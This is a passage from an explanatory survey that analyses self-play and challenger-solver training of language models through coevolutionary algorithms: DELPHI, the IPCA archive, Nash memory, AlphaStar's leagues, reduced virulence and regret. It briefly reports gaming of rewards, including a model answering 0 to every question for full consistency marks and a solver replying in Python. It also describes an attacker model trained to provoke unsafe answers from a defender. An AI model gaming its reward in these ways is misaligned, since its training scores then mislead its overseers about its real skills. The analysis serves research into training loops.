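All three tests are necessary. Without E3, L2 would appear the worst of the three and L3 would dominate the other two. Without E2, L2 would appear to dominate L1. Without E1, L1 and L3 would look identical. The set is complete only if no other test favours L1 over L3, which the table alone can't establish. A new learner could also require a new test.

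When a language-model trainer compares a solver before and after an update, the theorem's bound on the number of tests is very low, but it doesn't limit the work of finding them. One task on which the new version does better and one on which the old version does better would be enough to show that neither dominates. If the update did no damage, however, no task of the second kind exists, and the trainer could confirm that only by searching the whole space.

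### DELPHI

De Jong and Pollack turned the theorem into an algorithm called DELPHI, the source of their rule of rewarding tests that distinguish between learners. In DELPHI, a new learner can replace an existing one only if the new learner dominates the old one on the current tests. They had first tried keeping any learner that no other dominated, but found this could let the population get worse.

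They ran DELPHI on the numbers game with 50 learners and 50 tests, averaging over 100 runs. On the easiest version, it beat five other methods, including selection by average score. On the hardest version, they compared it with three methods that also rewarded tests for making distinctions. Two of these still over-specialised. One divided the credit for a distinction among all the tests that made it, and the other let a new test replace any test it dominated. DELPHI and the third method, a close variant, succeeded. Both let only a test's own offspring replace it, which kept tests of different skills in the population. Rewarding informative tests was therefore not enough without a way to keep them varied.

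In another experiment, they rotated the skills by 30 degrees, so the skills no longer matched the numbers that mutations changed. The tests still lined up with the rotated skills. De Jong and Pollack (2004) conclude in *Ideal evaluation from coevolution*, the journal account of this work, that accurate evaluation is possible even when nobody knows the underlying objectives.

These are artificial games with exact results, but the idea has some support elsewhere. Yo and de Jong evolved rules for deciding which of two values is more common in a row of nine cells, a problem with only 512 possible tests. With the same number of interactions between rules and tests, four kinds of coevolution beat an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that used all 512 tests. The best of the four gave tests extra credit for distinguishing between rules that few other tests could tell apart.

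Dominance becomes less useful as tests accumulate, because almost every learner is better than the others at something. Liskowski and Krawiec tried a compromise on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with nine levels of cooperation. They grouped tests on which candidates performed similarly and treated the average result in each group as an objective. With two groups, the best strategies scored 91.3% on average against random opponents, compared with 83.6% for random grouping and 81.5% for ordinary coevolution, which selects directly for the average. Selecting for the group averages therefore raised the overall average more than selecting for the overall average itself.

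### What language-model loops are aiming for

These results concern evolving populations, and applying them to language models is an inference from the reward rules. Those rules imply quite different goals.

One option is a challenger that tries to minimise the solver's reward. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, write their loop as such a game:

$$\min_{\text{challenger}}\ \max_{\text{solver}}\ \mathbb{E}[R(q,a)]$$

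Here $R(q,a)$ is the reward for answer $a$ to query $q$. This game is zero-sum, so its natural solution concept is the Nash equilibrium. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) names the equilibrium as the goal for a game in which an attacker writes prompts to provoke unsafe answers from a defender. It proves that at equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely, because otherwise the attacker could switch to a prompt that gets an unsafe answer. The result applies only if training reaches the equilibrium, and "safely" means according to the reward model.

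A worst-case goal makes sense for safety, where one bad answer may matter more than many good ones, but it makes less sense for general ability. *DUEL* (2026), which uses self-play for reasoning about images, shows that its solver at equilibrium is the best response to the claims its challenger produces, which may not be what users want. In the table of four solvers, the equilibrium solver scores 50 on both kinds of task, but if 90% of users' tasks were arithmetic, solver A would score 83.

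Kuba and colleagues also found that some of their runs degenerated into "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver answered most queries in Python, even where that was clearly unhelpful. They fixed this by having the original model score the quality of each exchange and adding that score to both players' rewards. They could then train for as long as they liked, but the fix also changed the goal. The game was no longer zero-sum, so the challenger was no longer simply looking for the solver's worst case.

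A challenger that seeks medium difficulty has yet another goal. R-Zero's challenger earns most when the solver's answers split about evenly. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) reward harder tasks more in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. Their challenger plants bugs in real software. It earns $1 - 1.8s$ for a valid bug, where $s$ is the share of attempts in which the solver fixes it, but gets −0.8 if the solver always or never fixes it. A bug fixed one time in eight therefore earns 0.775, compared with 0.1 for one fixed half the time.

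Suppose solver C solves 10% of arithmetic tasks and 80% of repairs. A challenger that minimises the solver's reward would set arithmetic, while one aiming for a 50% solve rate would set repairs, because 80 is closer to 50 than 10 is. C would then get no practice at arithmetic, its weakness. A real challenger could write easier arithmetic tasks instead, but nothing in its reward would favour those over harder repairs.

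A pass-rate target also doesn't rank solvers, since a challenger can find half-solved tasks for a weak solver as well as a strong one. Another worry is that the loop can settle only on tasks that the solver gets right half the time and can't learn, such as predicting a thoroughly scrambled number. If the solver can learn a half-solved task, its pass rate rises and the challenger moves on, so any useful learning has to happen before the loop settles.

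The trainer could instead maximise an average over real sources of tasks, as the Anchored Self-Play method does. This is the most direct way to state the model's purpose, but someone has to choose the sources and their weights. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) avoids the weights in a related setting, where an AI agent selects training data for a language model. The agent sees a separate score for each subject and a list of the model versions that no other version dominates. Its task is to push that frontier outwards without relying on a single overall score.

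### False gains and missing skills

The interaction requirement helps separate two ways a language-model loop can go wrong. One is a false gain, in which the solver's score improves but none of its skills do. Examples are the small model that earned full marks for consistency by answering 0 to every question, and the solver that replied in Python. Both violate the right-to-left direction of the requirement. *ParetoRSI-Gym* guards against false gains with a second set of benchmarks in the same subjects, which the agent never sees during a run.

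Chance can also produce false gains, because language models' answers vary randomly and trainers estimate pass rates from a few attempts. If two solvers each get a task right half the time, their scores after eight attempts each will differ about 80% of the time. A strict rule like DELPHI's would count these chance differences as distinctions, so a trainer using it would need many more attempts per task.

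The other kind of failure leads to over-specialisation. Every score is correct, but the current tasks leave out a skill that matters, as happens to L2 when E3 is missing.

The remedies are different. Checking answers with a code interpreter can prevent many false gains, but it won't add a missing kind of task. A wider range of tasks can expose missing skills, provided the answers used for scoring are correct.

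The pass rate measures disagreement among one solver's attempts. A challenger modelled on DELPHI would instead earn reward for tasks that separate different versions of the solver, which might help with some missing skills. With enough attempts to rule out chance, the scrambled-number task would earn nothing, because every version guesses equally well. A repair task that an old version solved and the new one fails would earn a reward and show that the solver had lost that skill.

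### Skills that no available test shows

The theorem covers only skills that some possible test can reveal, which is a serious limitation. DELPHI could recover the skills in the numbers game because every one of them affected some contest. In Absolute Zero, all the tests are small Python programs. A set of programs could make every distinction that such programs allow and still reveal nothing about how the solver treats an upset customer, so searching longer for better programs wouldn't help.

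Wei and colleagues make a similar point with a thought experiment about a person who can learn only by using a Python interpreter. That person could master Python, but couldn't learn the parts of real codebases that don't follow from the language's rules. They therefore place their loop inside real software repositories, so that it has a larger set of possible tests to draw on instead of searching the old set more thoroughly.

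Board games and video games largely avoid this difficulty. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) notes that the rules of Go, StarCraft and Dota fix the legal actions and the objective, while there is no comparable way to verify questions in ordinary language.

Pareto coevolution also has the opposite problem, because it protects every skill a test reveals, whether or not anyone wants it. If a solver gets much better at repairing software and slightly worse at reciting strings backwards, neither version dominates the other. A trainer would happily accept that exchange but must first decide that reciting strings doesn't count. *ParetoRSI-Gym* leaves that decision to people, who choose the subjects and benchmarks.

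A self-play loop can improve a model without a stated goal. Absolute Zero and R-Zero both improved on outside benchmarks with rewards based on difficulty, which don't define a best solver. The view is more useful for explaining why such gains may stop, and why a loop's own scores can't show whether they have.

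## The view that the loop forgets: archives, memories and populations

Even when a loop has a well-defined goal, the solver can still forget skills it has already learned. Each update to a language model changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine all its answers, in a direction that should raise its reward on the current tasks. If the challenger has moved from geometry to probability, an update might improve the solver's geometry, worsen it or leave it unchanged, without changing the reward.

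The hard part of keeping an archive of old opponents or tasks is deciding what to throw away, since keeping everything soon takes too many resources.

### Why keeping the best is not enough

A natural rule is to keep only the learners and tests that no other dominates. De Jong shows that this can fail with only two tests. Suppose a learner solves test A but not test B. B dominates A because it is harder, so the archive discards A. A second learner arrives that solves B but not A. It beats the first learner on the one remaining test and replaces it. Now no learner in the archive can solve A, and no test remains that would show the loss. If the archive had kept both tests, neither learner would have dominated the other and both would have stayed.

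Some challenger-solver loops discard the equivalent of test A on purpose. R-Zero's filter rejects problems on which the solver's answers nearly all agree, so once the solver masters a kind of problem, that kind drops out of training.

De Jong also considers keeping the runners-up. The archive would hold the learners that no other learner dominates, then a second layer of those that only the first layer dominates, and so on for $n$ layers, together with the tests that separate them. However large $n$ is, some sequence of arrivals defeats this scheme. Take two layers and three learners. L1 solves nothing, L2 solves test 1, and L3 solves tests 1 and 2. The archive keeps L2 and L3. Both solve test 1, so it no longer separates them and the archive drops it. New learners then arrive that have never faced test 1 and can't solve it:

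| New arrivals | Learners kept | Test kept | Kept learners that solve test 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | L2, L3 | 2 | L2, L3 |
| Test 3, and L4, which solves 2 and 3 | L3, L4 | 3 | L3 |
| Test 4, and L5, which solves 3 and 4 | L4, L5 | 4 | None |

Each new learner dominates all the others on the tests in use when it arrives, but after two arrivals the archive has lost a skill that both original members had. With $n$ layers, the same process takes $n$ arrivals.

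### Halls of fame, covering and the Nash memory

The usual archive is a hall of fame, which stores the winners of past generations and tests new learners against a sample of them. De Jong notes that this doesn't guarantee progress, because it selects opponents for how well they play rather than how much they reveal about the learner. A weak chess player with one unusual opening might expose a flaw that no champion would, but would never be stored. Similarly, a trainer who saved only the challenger's hardest tasks could miss an easy task that the solver can no longer do.

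Christopher Rosin's covering competitive algorithm, from a 1997 thesis, is stricter. It searches for a first-player strategy that beats every second-player strategy in the archive, then for a second-player strategy that beats every first-player strategy, and repeats. If the archive never discards anything, progress is guaranteed. This suits a problem like sorting, where a single network can pass every test. But if no learner can pass both of two tests, the search cannot succeed once the archive contains both. De Jong points out that the method then stalls at the first good compromise it finds, even though others equally good exist.

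Ficici and Pollack, in *A Game-Theoretic Memory Mechanism for Coevolution*, proposed a method that can handle such trade-offs. Their Nash memory stores a mixture of strategies and keeps others in reserve. In rock-paper-scissors, the mixture would be one-third of each move, which no single move beats on average. As the search finds new strategies, the mixture moves steadily towards a Nash equilibrium. This guarantee requires an unlimited reserve, since a limited one may discard a strategy that the mixture needs later. It also applies only to symmetric games, where both sides choose from the same strategies. Challenger-solver training isn't symmetric, because solvers and tasks are different kinds of thing. Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis (2006), in *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games*, extended the method to asymmetric games.

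### The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive

De Jong's own archive, known as IPCA, keeps the whole Pareto-optimal set and works when learners and tests are different kinds of thing. Each test is pass or fail, and a learner "solves" a set of tests if it passes all of them. Let $L_t$ and $T_t$ be the learners and tests in the archive at time $t$. Progress is monotonic if two conditions hold for every later time $t'$:

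1. For every set $S \subseteq T_t$ that some learner in $L_t$ solves, some learner in $L_{t'}$ also solves $S$.
2. There is a set $S \subseteq T_{t'}$ that some learner in $L_{t'}$ solves and no learner in $L_t$ solves.

The first condition rules out forgetting and the second rules out standing still. The archive meets both by following these rules:

- A new learner enters if no archived learner dominates it and none has exactly the same results.
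- A learner leaves only if another archived learner dominates it.
- A new test enters if the archive needs it to show that a new learner deserves a place, or if it defeats a new learner that no archived test defeats.
- Tests never leave.

In the earlier example, suppose the archive holds the first learner and test A when the second learner and test B arrive. On test A alone, the second learner looks worse than the first. Test B measures what the second learner can do, so the archive adds them both and keeps test A. If a third learner later solves both tests, it can replace the other two learners without loss.

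The first condition holds because a learner that solves $S$ leaves the archive only when another learner does at least as well on every archived test. Tests never leave, so all of $S$ is still there and the other learner solves it too. For the second condition, time advances only when a new learner enters. Let $S$ be all the archived tests that the new learner passes. If an older learner also passed all of $S$, it would do at least as well as the new learner on every archived test, so it would either dominate the new learner or match it exactly. The entry rule excludes both cases, so no older learner solves $S$.

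If there are finitely many possible learners and tests, and the search always has some chance of generating each one, the archive eventually reaches the Pareto-optimal set over all possible tests. But the archive can only preserve what the search finds.

De Jong tried IPCA on a harder version of compare-on-one with three skills. Each skill was rounded down to a multiple of 0.25 before a contest, so many small improvements didn't change the results, and mutations lowered skills more often than they raised them. In results averaged across 50 runs, IPCA steadily raised the learner's weakest skill over 10,000 generations. DELPHI failed because it accepts a new learner only if that learner dominates an old one, and on this problem the search had to explore before it could find such a learner. Without the rounding, both methods worked and DELPHI was faster. When de Jong removed the archive but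 kept the same search procedure, the learners quickly got worse.

This approach takes more storage and testing time because the set of tests grew throughout, although the set of learners stayed small. De Jong therefore developed a variant that keeps a fixed number of layers. The counterexample above shows that this variant can't guarantee progress, but it kept improving on the same problem with small archives. The guarantee may therefore matter less in practice than in theory, though one artificial game is weak evidence.

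### Keeping an equilibrium without an archive

Some algorithms may keep a good solution without an archive because enough copies of it survive. Benford and Lehre (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*, worked out when this happens for a strict equilibrium, where each side's strategy does better against the other's than any alternative would. They studied algorithms with two populations, in which mutated copies of selected parents replace both populations every generation.

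Let $\gamma$ be the share of all pairs, one member from each population, in which both play their equilibrium strategies. Let $q$ be the probability that mutation leaves a selected pair unchanged. They call an algorithm stable at $\gamma$ if populations that start with at least that share are overwhelmingly likely to keep it for a time that grows exponentially with population size. For an algorithm that compares two pairs at a time, on games with one strict equilibrium, they proved that stability follows if

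$$q > \frac{1}{(3\sqrt{\gamma} - 2\gamma)^2}$$

The right-hand side is lowest, at 64/81 or about 0.79, when $\gamma = 9/16$, meaning three-quarters of each population plays the equilibrium. Mutation can then alter about one in five selected pairs without endangering the equilibrium. At $\gamma = 1/4$, when half of each population plays it, the right-hand side reaches 1 and the guarantee disappears. Below that, they show that for some games no mutation rate is low enough. This makes sense because a strict equilibrium strategy is only sure to be best against an opponent that also plays the equilibrium. While rare, it mostly meets other opponents and may do badly against them.

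They also ran two algorithms on three games with known equilibria, using populations of 10,000. In every case, the boundary between keeping and losing the equilibrium fell within the range the theory predicted. In some games even a very small starting share survived, but they did not prove that a single copy would survive in general, and a new discovery usually begins as a single copy. Gentle mutation also slows the search for anything better.

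### Leagues of past opponents

Researchers who train game-playing agents by reinforcement learning adopted similar ideas to keep the agents from cycling through the same strategies. In fictitious self-play, an agent trains against the average of its opponents' past strategies, not just the latest one. A related method, policy-space response oracles, keeps a growing population of agents and trains each new one against a mixture of the existing ones, usually a Nash equilibrium.

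The best-known example is DeepMind's AlphaStar, the first system to beat a professional player at the strategy game StarCraft II. *AlphaStar* (Arulkumaran, Cully and Togelius, 2019) describes the version that DeepMind revealed in January 2019. It first learned to imitate human players, and then a population of agents trained against one another, some of them to beat a particular rival. StarCraft has no single best strategy, so the finished system was a set of agents drawn from the population's Nash equilibrium. The version that DeepMind published later that year trained its main agents against a league of agents. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (Anne, Syrkis and colleagues, 2025) credits the league with preventing strategy collapse and helping the agents avoid forgetting.

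A main agent in a league is a neural network whose weights keep changing, so it can forget skills just as a language-model solver can. The league protects those skills only indirectly, by providing opponents that can beat the agent if it loses them. Reusing earlier solutions can also slow discovery. In a simulated battle game, Anne and colleagues found that starting each generation's search from scratch, instead of seeding it with earlier solutions, led to more open-ended results. The opponents still came from the previous generation, so an experimenter can keep old opponents without building new players from old ones.

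### Language models that write the players

Three studies from 2026 use language models to write competing programs. The programs evolve while the model stays fixed, so these studies closely resemble the older archive experiments.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used Core War, a 1984 game in which short programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. In each round, GPT-4.1 mini wrote and modified warriors to find one that did well in a battle with all the earlier champions. The winner then joined the list of opponents, and earlier champions never changed.

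To see what happens without a history, they first evolved one warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Together, these specialists beat or tied 96.3% of the human warriors, but a typical specialist beat or tied only 27.9%. They then ran the full method from 96 different starting points and varied how many past champions each new warrior faced. Increasing that number from one to ten cut the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among champions by 77%. This is good evidence that a longer history reduces cycling, but weaker evidence that memory is necessary for progress, because warriors became better all-rounders over the rounds at every history length, including one. The changing opponents seem to account for some of the improvement in general skill.

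In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried a similar archive in a capture-the-flag game between teams of three simulated boats. A language model rewrote strategy programs of 500 to 1,700 lines. Each new champion joined the pool of opponents with a high weight. The system also doubled the weight of the champion's hardest opponent, and checked promising strategies over 20 games per opponent instead of three.

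After 400 iterations with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the evolved strategies won 61.7% of games against five opponents they had never faced. The best comparison system, which used a fixed pool of opponents, won 34.2% of those games, though it won 78.0% against familiar opponents. The comparison matched the number of iterations but not the amount of compute, and the new system used extra compute for evaluation.

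Li and colleagues also removed each component in turn, using a different model and a single run for each. The complete system scored 0.521 on a measure that combines wins and margins. It scored 0.450 without the growing pool of champions and 0.385 without the 20-game checks. Removing all three components gave 0.432, so their effects are not additive. On this limited evidence, measuring each strategy accurately mattered more than keeping old champions.

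*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to challenger-solver training, because one side writes environments and the other writes programs, called policies, to act in them. GPT-5.2 played both roles in mazes, two-dimensional navigation and simulated driving. At each iteration, the model wrote several candidate policies for the newest environment, and the system stored the best one. The system then tested every stored policy in every stored environment and computed the mixture of policies with the highest success rate in its worst environment. Finally, the model wrote new candidate environments, and the system stored the one in which that mixture did worst.

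If $m_{ij}$ is the success rate of policy $i$ in environment $j$, the mixture's weights are

$$p^* = \arg\max_p\ \min_j \sum_i p_i\, m_{ij}$$

Suppose an old policy succeeds 90% of the time in an old environment and 30% in a new one, while the latest policy succeeds 40% of the time in the old environment and 80% in the new one. Using the old policy in 40% of episodes and the latest in 60% gives 60% success in both environments, compared with 40% in the old one for the latest policy alone.

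Sygkounas and colleagues found this pattern. The latest policy got worse at some earlier environments, while the mixture held up across the stored collection, though they report mainly a single representative run. The mixture's advantage was smaller on outside tests. On an unfamiliar driving map, it succeeded 71% of the time and the latest policy 62%, averaged over two runs. On three standard maze tests, both succeeded every time. Choosing among all stored policies with equal probability succeeded only 13% of the time on the driving map, so keeping old policies was useful only with a good rule for choosing among them.

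### A population of trained solvers

These three systems never update the language model's weights. *PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) does train weights, in one population of four challengers and another of four solvers. Each challenger or solver is an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a shared 7-billion-parameter model that doesn't change. The tasks are the same three kinds of Python puzzle as in Absolute Zero. At each step, the system matches challengers with solvers, favouring pairs of similar strength. A challenger's reward is one minus its solver's pass rate, but it gets nothing if every attempt fails and a penalty if the task is invalid. Every ten steps, the system replaces the weakest quarter of each population with altered copies or combinations of the strongest.

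After 200 steps, the population's average score beat that of a single adapter trained in both roles:

| Benchmark | Single adapter | Population average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 76.8 | 78.7 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 69.3 | 70.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | 17.3 | 27.0 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 59.4 | 69.8 |
| Average of seven mathematics tests | 34.1 | 38.2 |

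Each of the eight adapters had the same training budget as the single adapter, so the population received eight times as many updates in total. The run took only 1.31 times as long because the adapters shared most of the computation.

The single adapter's programs became simpler during training, and by step 100 they included one that just multiplied its input by three. The population's programs became more complex and more varied, and its solvers' pass rates rose and fell in waves. Creus Castanyer and colleagues interpret the waves as an arms race. Forgetting could also produce waves, if challengers returned to tasks that the solvers could no longer do. But the growing complexity and variety of the programs fit an arms race better, since a simple cycle would mostly repeat earlier programs.

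The results provide little evidence about memory, however. One challenger and one solver with separate adapters were enough to avoid the decline and beat the single adapter on most benchmarks. Creus Castanyer and colleagues conclude that separating the roles was the main cause of the improvement. The population also differs from an archive because all its members continue to train, and the system replaces weak members without first checking whether they have skills that the others lack.

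### Whether the guarantees carry over

The archive proofs depend on a stored learner staying unchanged, which is true of a warrior or a driving policy saved in a file. But in ordinary challenger-solver training, the solver is one set of weights, and each update overwrites the previous version. IPCA discards a learner only after another has done at least as well on every stored test, whereas GRPO updates the solver without this check. Benford and Lehre's result doesn't apply here either, because it requires many unaltered copies to survive each generation, and training a single solver leaves none.

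A trainer could save old versions of the solver, which would take only tens of megabytes each if they were stored as adapters. But the guarantee would apply to the collection, not to any one model. IPCA guarantees that for each set of tests an earlier learner solved, some archived learner can still solve that set. This allows skills to stay in separate learners forever, such as arithmetic in one and software repair in another. A trainer who wants a single model would still have to combine them. Choosing between them at random gives only an average, like the 60% in the example of the old and latest policies, when a single policy with both skills could have scored 90% and 80%.

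Many loops store tasks instead and train the solver on them again, as Pu and colleagues did in their stable runs. The solver can still lose the skill needed for a stored task. GRPO provides no training signal when all attempts at a task get the same reward, so practising a task that the solver always gets right changes nothing. Once the pass rate has fallen to 1%, practice is nearly as useless, since all eight attempts will fail about 92% of the time. Replay works best when the skill has weakened but not disappeared. The trainer therefore has to revisit each kind of task often enough to catch the loss early, which becomes harder as the store grows. Saving a correct solution with each task would help, because the solver could then be trained to imitate it.

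The proofs also assume repeatable results, so IPCA is vulnerable to the same chance differences as DELPHI. If two identical solvers each have a 90% chance of passing any given task, and each is tested once on 100 stored tasks, the chance that the first does at least as well as the second on every task is $0.91^{100}$, or less than one in ten thousand. IPCA would therefore almost always admit the second solver as a new discovery, and the archive would fill up with duplicates.

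With few tasks, the opposite error is more likely. Suppose the archive has five tasks, and its current solver has a 90% pass rate on each while a new solver has an 80% pass rate. If each solver attempts each task once, there is about a 15% chance that the worse solver appears to dominate the better one and replaces it. The first half of the proof then fails, because it assumes that a replacement is at least as good as the solver it replaces.

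Li and colleagues met this problem in preliminary experiments, where scores from three games had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with scores from 20 to 40 games (1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relationship). More attempts per task reduce the error, but they also multiply the computation needed to test against an archive that keeps growing.

An archive that never deletes tests also keeps the ones with wrong answers. If a loop labels its tasks by majority vote, some stored answers will be wrong, and IPCA would protect a solver for agreeing with them. Its guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of the stored answers.

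None of the four language-model systems combines a permanent archive with a solver whose weights change, so their results don't show how much forgetting contributes to failures like R-Zero's decline after its third round. A trainer could measure this by saving verified tasks from each stage and testing every later solver on all of them, with many attempts per task. If later solvers did worse on the early tasks, the loop would be forgetting. If their scores on those tasks held steady while scores on outside benchmarks fell, either the decline would have another cause or the solvers would be forgetting skills that the saved tasks didn't test.

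## The view that difficulty is badly set

A solver can stop improving even if it forgets nothing, because GRPO gets no signal from tasks that are far too hard or far too easy. On this view, loops fail because the challenger gets too far ahead of the solver or falls too far behind. The remedy is to reward the challenger most for tasks the solver sometimes gets right.

### Reduced virulence

John Cartlidge and Seth Bullock developed a version of this remedy in the early 2000s, inspired by a rabbit disease. In 1950, Australia released the myxoma virus to control its rabbits, and at first the virus killed more than 99% of those it infected. Milder strains then spread, partly because a rabbit that lives longer has more time to pass on the virus. Cartlidge argues that the tests in a coevolutionary algorithm, which Hillis called parasites, should be milder too, because a test that every learner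 fails can't show which learners are better.

Reduced virulence rewards a parasite most for winning a set fraction of its contests. If $x$ is the parasite's score and $v$ is the virulence, which the experimenter sets between 0.5 and 1, its fitness is

$$f(x) = \frac{2x}{v} - \frac{x^2}{v^2} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{x}{v}\right)^2$$

The second form shows that fitness reaches its maximum of 1 when $x = v$. At $v = 1$, winning more is always better, as in ordinary coevolution. At $v = 0.5$, the formula becomes $4x(1-x)$. Cartlidge calculates $x$ by dividing each parasite's wins by those of the parasite with the most wins in its generation, so $x$ is not quite a win rate. At $v = 0.75$, the fittest parasite wins three-quarters as often as the one with the most wins.

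Cartlidge tested this on a numbers game with one skill. Each individual was a string of 100 binary digits, and the string with more 1s won. To give the parasites an advantage, Cartlidge made 90% of their mutations produce a 1, compared with 50% for the learners. Under ordinary scoring, the two populations disengaged within 50 generations and did not recover. With $v = 0.75$ from the start, they stayed engaged and both reached a higher standard. But switching to $v = 0.75$ after they had disengaged made no difference, because once every parasite wins every contest, they all have the same score and any formula will give them equal fitness.

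Milder parasites also push learners less. When Cartlidge made a single population compete against itself, so that it couldn't disengage, the average share of 1s reached 99.1% at $v = 1$, 94.8% at $v = 0.75$ and only 75.1% at $v = 0.5$. The best setting is therefore the highest virulence that keeps the two sides engaged, and this can change during a run. Cartlidge tried raising $v$ when scores varied widely and lowering it when they were similar. This method reached about 99% in the same test and also reduced disengagement in the two-population game. Cartlidge and Ait-Boudaoud later used machine learning to tune $v$ continuously in *Autonomous virulence adaptation improves coevolutionary optimization*.

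The sorting-network results are more encouraging because the problem is less artificial. Cartlidge evolved networks of 45 exchanges to sort 13 items and averaged 30 runs for each setting. Both $v = 0.75$ and $v = 0.5$ beat ordinary coevolution, especially in small populations. Without a grid to keep opponents local, ordinary coevolution did no better than random test lists until the populations reached 100. Disengagement is less likely in large populations, which may be one reason Hillis did well with 65,536 networks. Adjusting $v$ automatically was no better here than fixing it at 0.75 or 0.5.

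Cartlidge also compared an earlier remedy, Christopher Rosin's phantom parasite, which slightly reduces the score of any parasite that wins every contest, so that it earns about the same as one that loses once. This still encourages parasites to win almost every contest. The phantom parasite helped in the numbers game, but less than reduced virulence when the parasites had a large advantage, and it also did worse than reduced virulence on sorting networks.

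### Rewarding half-solved tasks

R-Zero's challenger reward has a similar shape. If $\hat p$ is the share of the solver's answers that match its most common answer, the reward before any penalty for repetition is

$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

Huang and colleagues justify this with a lower bound on how far the solver is from the best policy it could learn. The bound is $\hat p(1-\hat p)/2\beta^2$, where $\beta$ is a constant from the training objective, and it is greatest at $\hat p = 0.5$. But this is only a lower bound, so the solver could have more to learn from a task it rarely gets right than from one it gets right half the time.

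GRPO gives a more direct reason to care about $p(1-p)$. Suppose $k$ of $G$ attempts are correct, so that the pass rate is $p = k/G$. Subtracting the group average gives each correct attempt a weight of $1-p$ and each wrong attempt a weight of $-p$. As before, $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average directions of change that make the correct and wrong attempts more likely. The average update over the group is then

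$$\frac{k}{G}(1-p)\,\bar{s}_+ - \frac{G-k}{G}\,p\,\bar{s}_- = p(1-p)(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

So $p(1-p)$, which is also the variance of the rewards, determines how strongly the group's results move the solver. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which leaves the multiplier $\sigma$ from Bay and Yearick's rule. As $p$ moves away from 1/2, $\sigma$ falls more slowly than $p(1-p)$, so a group with 10% correct still gets 60% of the maximum multiplier.

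The next table compares several reward rules at three pass rates. The values for reduced virulence are based on the assumption that the solver always fails the hardest current task, so $x$ is one minus the pass rate. The values for R-Zero use the pass rate for agreement. *CompassPlay* (2026) gives Absolute Zero's rule as one minus the pass rate for any task that the solver gets right on some attempts but not all.

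| Rule | Pass rate 0.1 | Pass rate 0.5 | Pass rate 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reduced virulence, $v = 0.5$ | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Reduced virulence, $v = 0.75$ | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| R-Zero | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Absolute Zero | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

R-Zero and reduced virulence at $v = 0.5$ look alike here, but they behave differently if every task has a 50% pass rate. R-Zero's challenger then earns its full reward, so no change would increase its reward. Under reduced virulence, every task ties for best, so each has a score of 1 and a fitness of 0, and a new task that wins half as often would have higher fitness. Cartlidge saw this help in the coin-tossing game, where the predictors first split into the two brittle groups described earlier, then became generalists as the tossers moved away from winning half their contests.

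A rule that favours hard tasks has to allow for chance, because the solver may fail every attempt at a task it can sometimes do. Wei and colleagues analyse this for their bug-planting challenger, which earns $1 - 1.8s$ for a share $s$ of successful repairs but −0.8 if all eight attempts fail. For a bug with a true pass rate of $p$, the expected reward is

$$R(p) = 1 - 1.8p - 1.8(1-p)^8$$

The challenger's expected reward peaks at a pass rate of about 0.26, close to the 0.2 or so that Wei and colleagues report. The expected reward is only 0.16 for a bug that the solver fixes one time in eight on average, compared with 0.37 at the peak. The number of attempts per task therefore affects how hard the challenger should make its tasks.

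### Regret

A different measure of difficulty comes from unsupervised environment design, a branch of reinforcement learning in which an algorithm, the generator, creates the environments an agent trains in. A generator that earns reward whenever the agent fails tends to produce impossible environments. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) avoids this by adding a second agent, the antagonist, and rewarding the generator for the antagonist's score minus the first agent's. This difference estimates the first agent's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible performance.

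Applied to a challenger with a strong and a weak solver, the idea would give rewards like these:

| Task | Strong solver's pass rate | Weak solver's pass rate | Regret | Reward for a half-solved task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicting a coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Learnable | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Hard but learnable | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

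The last column applies R-Zero's formula to the weak solver's pass rate. An impossible task has no regret because the strong solver fails it too. A coin toss also has none because both solvers do equally well, whereas a pass-rate target can reward it. Ficici and Pollack's friendly and hostile learners used the same principle. In the 2020 experiments, agents trained with regret did better in unfamiliar environments than agents trained in random environments or against a purely hostile generator.

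A suitable strong solver is hard to find. A larger model would be an anchor from outside the self-play loop, and two copies of the same model may differ mainly by chance. Regret also doesn't reward tasks that neither solver can do yet but both could learn. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) instead rewards a challenger when several solvers disagree, although disagreement alone doesn't show that any of them is right.

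### Two opposite failures on Countdown

In the Countdown puzzle, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 44 from 26, 4 and 2 as (26 − 4) × 2. In *When Can a Model Write Its Own Curriculum?*, a 2026 Stanford course report, Allen and Stäblein trained two copies of a half-billion-parameter model on this puzzle, one as challenger and one as solver. They used a relative of GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others. A brute-force program removed unsolvable puzzles, so impossible tasks could not explain any remaining problem with difficulty.

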